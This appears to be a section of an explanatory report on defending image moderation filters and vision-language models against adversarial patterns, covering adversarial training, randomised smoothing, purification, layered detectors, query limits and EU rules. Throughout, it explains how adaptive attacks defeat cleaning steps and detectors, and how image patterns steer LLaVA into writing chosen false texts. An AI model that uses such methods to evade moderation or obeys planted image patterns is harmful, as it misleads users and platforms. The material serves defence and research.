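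On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, the best model in that list gets 78.8% of ordinary pictures right and 62.12% under attack. The list doesn't include the highest published results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% under attack with the same budget, using a model with a billion weights and more than a billion pictures. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% under AutoAttack.

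Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary models get 99.5% right on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, but they often have better designs too, so *VanillaBench* also compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Papers on robust models rarely report this gap, although a company choosing a filter needs to know it. *VanillaBench* argues that a loss of two points might be acceptable in exchange for protection, while a loss of ten could make a model unusable.

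#### What the training costs

In adversarial training, each round includes an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a round takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one when it uses the ten-step attack common for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photos in ten categories. Their best model classified 73.71% of photos correctly under attack and 93.68% without one. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million generated pictures.

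Developers can avoid some of this computation. Training for the billion-weight ImageNet model mostly used shrunken pictures and one-step attacks, followed by a short period with full-size pictures and three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller model, halving the pictures' width and height cut the computation for the first stage by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and fitted their losses with formulas, of which the simplest is

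loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow, but E remains. Even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. This prediction stretches the formula across nine orders of magnitude and assumes today's training methods, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

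Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. On average they labelled about 64% correctly, 25 percentage points lower than for the same pictures without patterns. Some patterns made a horse, for example, look like another animal to people too. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

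The estimate is rough because it comes from three colleagues looking at pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Still, the finding fits the evidence that some patterns, especially those computed on robust models, contain features people can see. The team estimates that people would get about 96% of the valid pictures right, which leaves a large gap between people and models.

Other scores may be too high because many of the best models learn from millions of generated pictures. Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that these pictures can resemble the benchmark's test pictures closely enough to inflate robust accuracy.

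All these figures also apply only to patterns within the stated budget. The attacks on commercial assistants mostly used a budget of 16/255, and the advertisers on Baidu Tieba had no limit on how much they could change a picture. In Google's tests, training on computed patterns didn't help a model recognise visibly altered photos.

### Proving that a small pattern can't work

AutoAttack can show only that four particular attacks failed, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern below a certain size can change the system's answer.

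The best-known method for large pictures is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no pattern shorter than

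R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the winner. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose that σ = 0.5, and that 90% of the noisy copies of a photo get the label "violent" and 10% get "harmless". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

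The proof works because the noisy copies of a slightly altered photo overlap heavily with those of the original, so most of them could have come from either. Whatever classifier is used, an attack pattern of length 0.3 can at worst lower the share of votes for "violent" from 90% to about 75%, and a pattern of length 0.64 can at worst produce a tie.

This is a real guarantee, but it covers very little. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness step gives a pattern of length

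√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52

which is more than twice the certified length. The guarantee would cover a change of 163 steps to a single value, but not a change of one step to all of them. The cat attack allowed two steps for each of 268,203 values, a length of up to about 4.1.

A more decisive vote gives a larger radius, but the system can only estimate pA, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the system could be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.9931, which certifies a radius of about 1.23. Passing 1.52 would take a unanimous vote of roughly 6,000 copies. Classifying each upload thousands of times would be very expensive for a social network.

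More noise also gives a larger radius, as long as the classifier can still recognise the picture. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the range from black to white. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

Even a certificate proving that no faint pattern can change a system's output would not cover larger changes. Rotating or cropping a photo usually changes its pixel values far more than a faint pattern does, so the certificate would not protect against most of the edits that people already use to get past filters.

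### Cleaning pictures and detecting patterns

A platform could leave its classifier unchanged and try to remove patterns first, by compressing, blurring or denoising each picture. Such defences often look excellent in their first tests because the test attack can't adjust its pattern to survive the cleaning step.

Suppose a platform rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before passing the image to the original four-pixel classifier. As with JPEG's rounding, the gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack fails and the system appears robust in the test.

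An adaptive attacker ignores the rounding and chooses a direction using the classifier's own weights. Moving each pixel of the violent photo by 0.051 gives (0.549, 0.451, 0.449, 0.551). The platform rounds this to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6), which scores −0.06, so the label becomes "harmless". Without the rounding, the same change would have left the score at 0.0086 and the label at "violent", so the attack worked here only because of the defence.

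In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradients being useless to an attacker. They broke six completely and the seventh partly. For cleaning steps with no usable gradient, they ran the real step forwards but replaced it with a simple approximation when computing the gradient. For defences that made random changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation.

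The same mistake still turns up with newer techniques. In diffusion-based purification, the system adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attack pattern too. Kassis and colleagues reported in *DiffBreak* (2025) that earlier tests of this defence had computed the gradients incorrectly. The tests had also tried each altered picture only once, although the cleaning is random and a real attacker can submit the same picture again. If an altered picture has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. With both problems corrected, the defence collapsed. Taking a vote over several cleaned copies restored some protection, but Kassis and colleagues designed another attack that defeated the vote as well.

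Adversarial training can also produce misleading gradients. *Auto-ART* mentions evidence of this for certain settings of TRADES, a popular version of the method that Bartoldson and colleagues used. This is a reason to test such models in several ways, though their record may still be right, since AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients.

A detector that looks for signs of an attack pattern has a similar weakness. An attacker who knows about it can minimise

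loss for the wanted label + c · (detector's suspicion)

and search for a picture that fools both systems, where c sets how much weight the detector gets. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors in 2017 by adapting the loss in this way.

Cleaning pictures can still stop attackers who don't know about it or can't try again. For example, Facebook's normal upload processing cut the success of ordinary patterns by more than half, but had much less effect on patterns designed to survive it.

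### Can vision-language models learn to resist?

Adversarial training is harder to apply to AI assistants because training their image encoders already takes a lot of computing power. Earlier researchers therefore took a finished CLIP encoder and briefly trained it on attacked ImageNet photos. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Double Visual Defense*, 2025) instead attacked the pictures during the encoder's main training, which used a huge collection of captioned web images. They then built the encoder into the open vision-language model LLaVA and, in some versions, attacked the pictures again while teaching the combined model to answer questions.

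The table shows how accurately four versions answered questions about pictures. The attacks had full access to the model and accepted any wrong answer.

| Version of LLaVA | Ordinary pictures | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Encoder briefly trained on attacks (FARE) | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Encoder attacked during its main training | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
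| The same encoder, with the strongest attacks in the second stage too | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The third version looks better than ordinary LLaVA even without an attack, but its encoder is larger and receives more detailed pictures. When ordinary LLaVA used an encoder that received pictures of the same size, it scored 76.6% and the third version scored 75.9%. This loss of 0.7 percentage points is very small given how much more resistant the third version is to attacks.

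The new encoder did much worse than ordinary CLIP on some kinds of picture. Without an attack, it classified 37.8% of satellite pictures correctly, compared with 61.4% for ordinary CLIP. Under attack, it classified 5.0% correctly. Adversarial training also often adds five to ten times the usual computation, and this encoder took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

The team also tried to make the models write six specific texts, such as a warning to sell stocks, using ten pictures for each. With a budget of 16/255, the attack always worked on ordinary LLaVA but only twice in 60 tries on the most heavily trained version. Even failed attacks can make the model describe pictures less well. When the attacker tried to produce one of the texts, a false claim about vaccines, the model's description score fell from 107.5 at 4/255 to 52.1 at 16/255.

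Some of the strongest patterns against the trained models contained visible pieces of the target text, which a user is more likely to notice. Training had apparently blocked many of the invisible attacks, so the search partly produced patterns that wrote the text into the picture.

These results show that a vision-language model can learn to resist small patterns, at least if it is built on CLIP, but not that today's assistants have learned to. Attacks using patterns of up to 16/255 still worked on commercial assistants in 2026, and training on patterns of up to 8/255, as in *Double Visual Defense*, might not be enough to stop them.

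### Checks around the model

A platform can use more than one classifier to make its decisions. In one experiment in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023) used a public surrogate model to compute patterns for 50 sexually explicit pictures, then sent the pictures to five detectors. The table shows the share each detector caught.

| Detector | No pattern | Square Attack | Square Attack and blur | AutoAttack |
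|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 80% | 22% | 4% | 22% |
| Yahoo | 84% | 6% | 4% | 56% |
| Amazon | 90% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Microsoft | 96% | 68% | 94% | 90% |
| Google | 90% | 76% | 76% | 88% |

Square Attack followed by a blur almost completely defeated Clarifai's and Yahoo's detectors but hardly affected Microsoft's. A platform that blocked every picture flagged by at least one of the five detectors would have caught at least 94% of them. Google's detector alone caught at least 76% of the altered pictures in every test, so when Bethany and colleagues write that over 60% could "fully evade detection", they can't mean that those pictures got past all five detectors.

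Using several detectors also causes more false alarms. If each of five detectors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless photos, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag almost 5%. On a platform with a million uploads a day, that is about 49,000 harmless photos, compared with 10,000 for a single detector.

The benefit of using several detectors also depends on how much they differ. In 2018, advertisers got pictures past at least one of four detectors, and more than a third of those pictures got past all four. An attacker who knows which detectors a platform uses can also compute a pattern on several surrogate models at once.

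#### Limits on repeated attempts

Query attacks often need thousands of answers from the hidden model. A platform can make these attacks impractical by limiting uploads, delaying its decisions, withholding scores, or closing accounts that keep posting near-identical versions of a banned photo.

None of these defences stops a transfer attack, which needs no answers from the target system. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attacked GPT-5, they did almost as well by querying an open model as by querying GPT-5 itself. Query limits are also less effective if the attacker can test versions of a picture on a paid labelling service that resembles the platform's filter.

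#### Human review

A photo that fools the filter normally reaches reviewers only if a user reports it or the platform picks it for a random check. Random checks work much better against mass posting than against a single photo. Suppose that reviewers look at one in every thousand photos that the filter has passed. A photo posted once has a 0.1% chance of a check. In the Baidu Tieba case where 251 users posted the same picture 4,171 times, the chance that reviewers would have seen at least one copy is

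1 − 0.999⁴¹⁷¹ ≈ 98%

and the platform could then have used a perceptual hash to look for the others. An attacker who alters a photo to mislead one person, or to get one false answer from an assistant, has little to fear from random checks.

#### Repairing and covering pictures

Bethany and colleagues combined several defences in a system called UGuard, which splits a picture into coarse and fine detail. The team assumes that most attack patterns sit in the fine detail, so UGuard keeps the coarse part and rebuilds the fine part from pieces learned from clean pictures. A classifier trained on attacked pictures then classifies the rebuilt picture as safe or unsafe.

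If a picture looks unsafe, UGuard tries to cover only the harmful part. It divides the picture into about 30 regions and picks, for example, the eight that contributed most to the classifier's decision. Each of the eight can be blacked out or left visible, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and UGuard tries them all. It favours versions that the classifier labels safe and that cover as little as possible. If the result still looks unsafe, UGuard enlarges the black areas, up to a limit, and if that fails it rejects the picture. Covering the harmful part could also spare human reviewers from seeing the worst of a picture while leaving them enough to judge it.

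In tests on sexually explicit pictures, AutoAttack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 93.33% to 0%, while UGuard still got 84.11% right. This is a good sign, because UGuard had not trained on AutoAttack. But the team claims only that UGuard is suitable for known attacks. They did not study attacks designed to beat its rebuilding step, the kind of attack that defeated many earlier cleaning methods.

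The paper's abstract gives 91.47% as the share of adversarial unsafe images that UGuard safely covered, in a sentence that also mentions more than 64,000 test images. The 91.47% comes from a much smaller test of 1,020 pictures from 4chan, Twitter and a site for violent images. UGuard made 445 of 510 sexually explicit pictures and 488 of 510 self-harm pictures safe to view. All 1,020 had been labelled and detected as unsafe beforehand, and the team describes no check for attack patterns in them. The figure therefore measures how well UGuard covers the harmful part of a picture it has already caught, and is weak evidence of how many altered pictures would get past it.

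### What rules require

Comiter's 2019 report advised policymakers to create "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for companies that handle card payments. Before using an AI system, an organisation would assess how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, and whether a simpler system would be safer. It would then protect the system and its data, and plan its response to an attack. Comiter wanted regulators to make this compulsory for government systems and high-risk private ones, and optional elsewhere.

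The 2025 terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary. It gives developers shared names for attacks and describes possible defences, including adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour. It warns that these defences reduce accuracy and require more computing power, and it sets no minimum for accuracy under attack.

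Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It also explicitly requires technical solutions to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that use adversarial examples. It doesn't set a perturbation budget, a required test or a pass mark, so a provider could argue that human review and limits on queries are more appropriate for its system than adversarial training.

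Under the original Act, Article 15 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a provider already has to comply depends on whether that proposal has been adopted.

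Article 15 would not cover most of the filters that uploaders try to fool, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include the moderation of photos on social networks. The list does include certain kinds of face recognition, hiring software and systems that help decide who gets public benefits.
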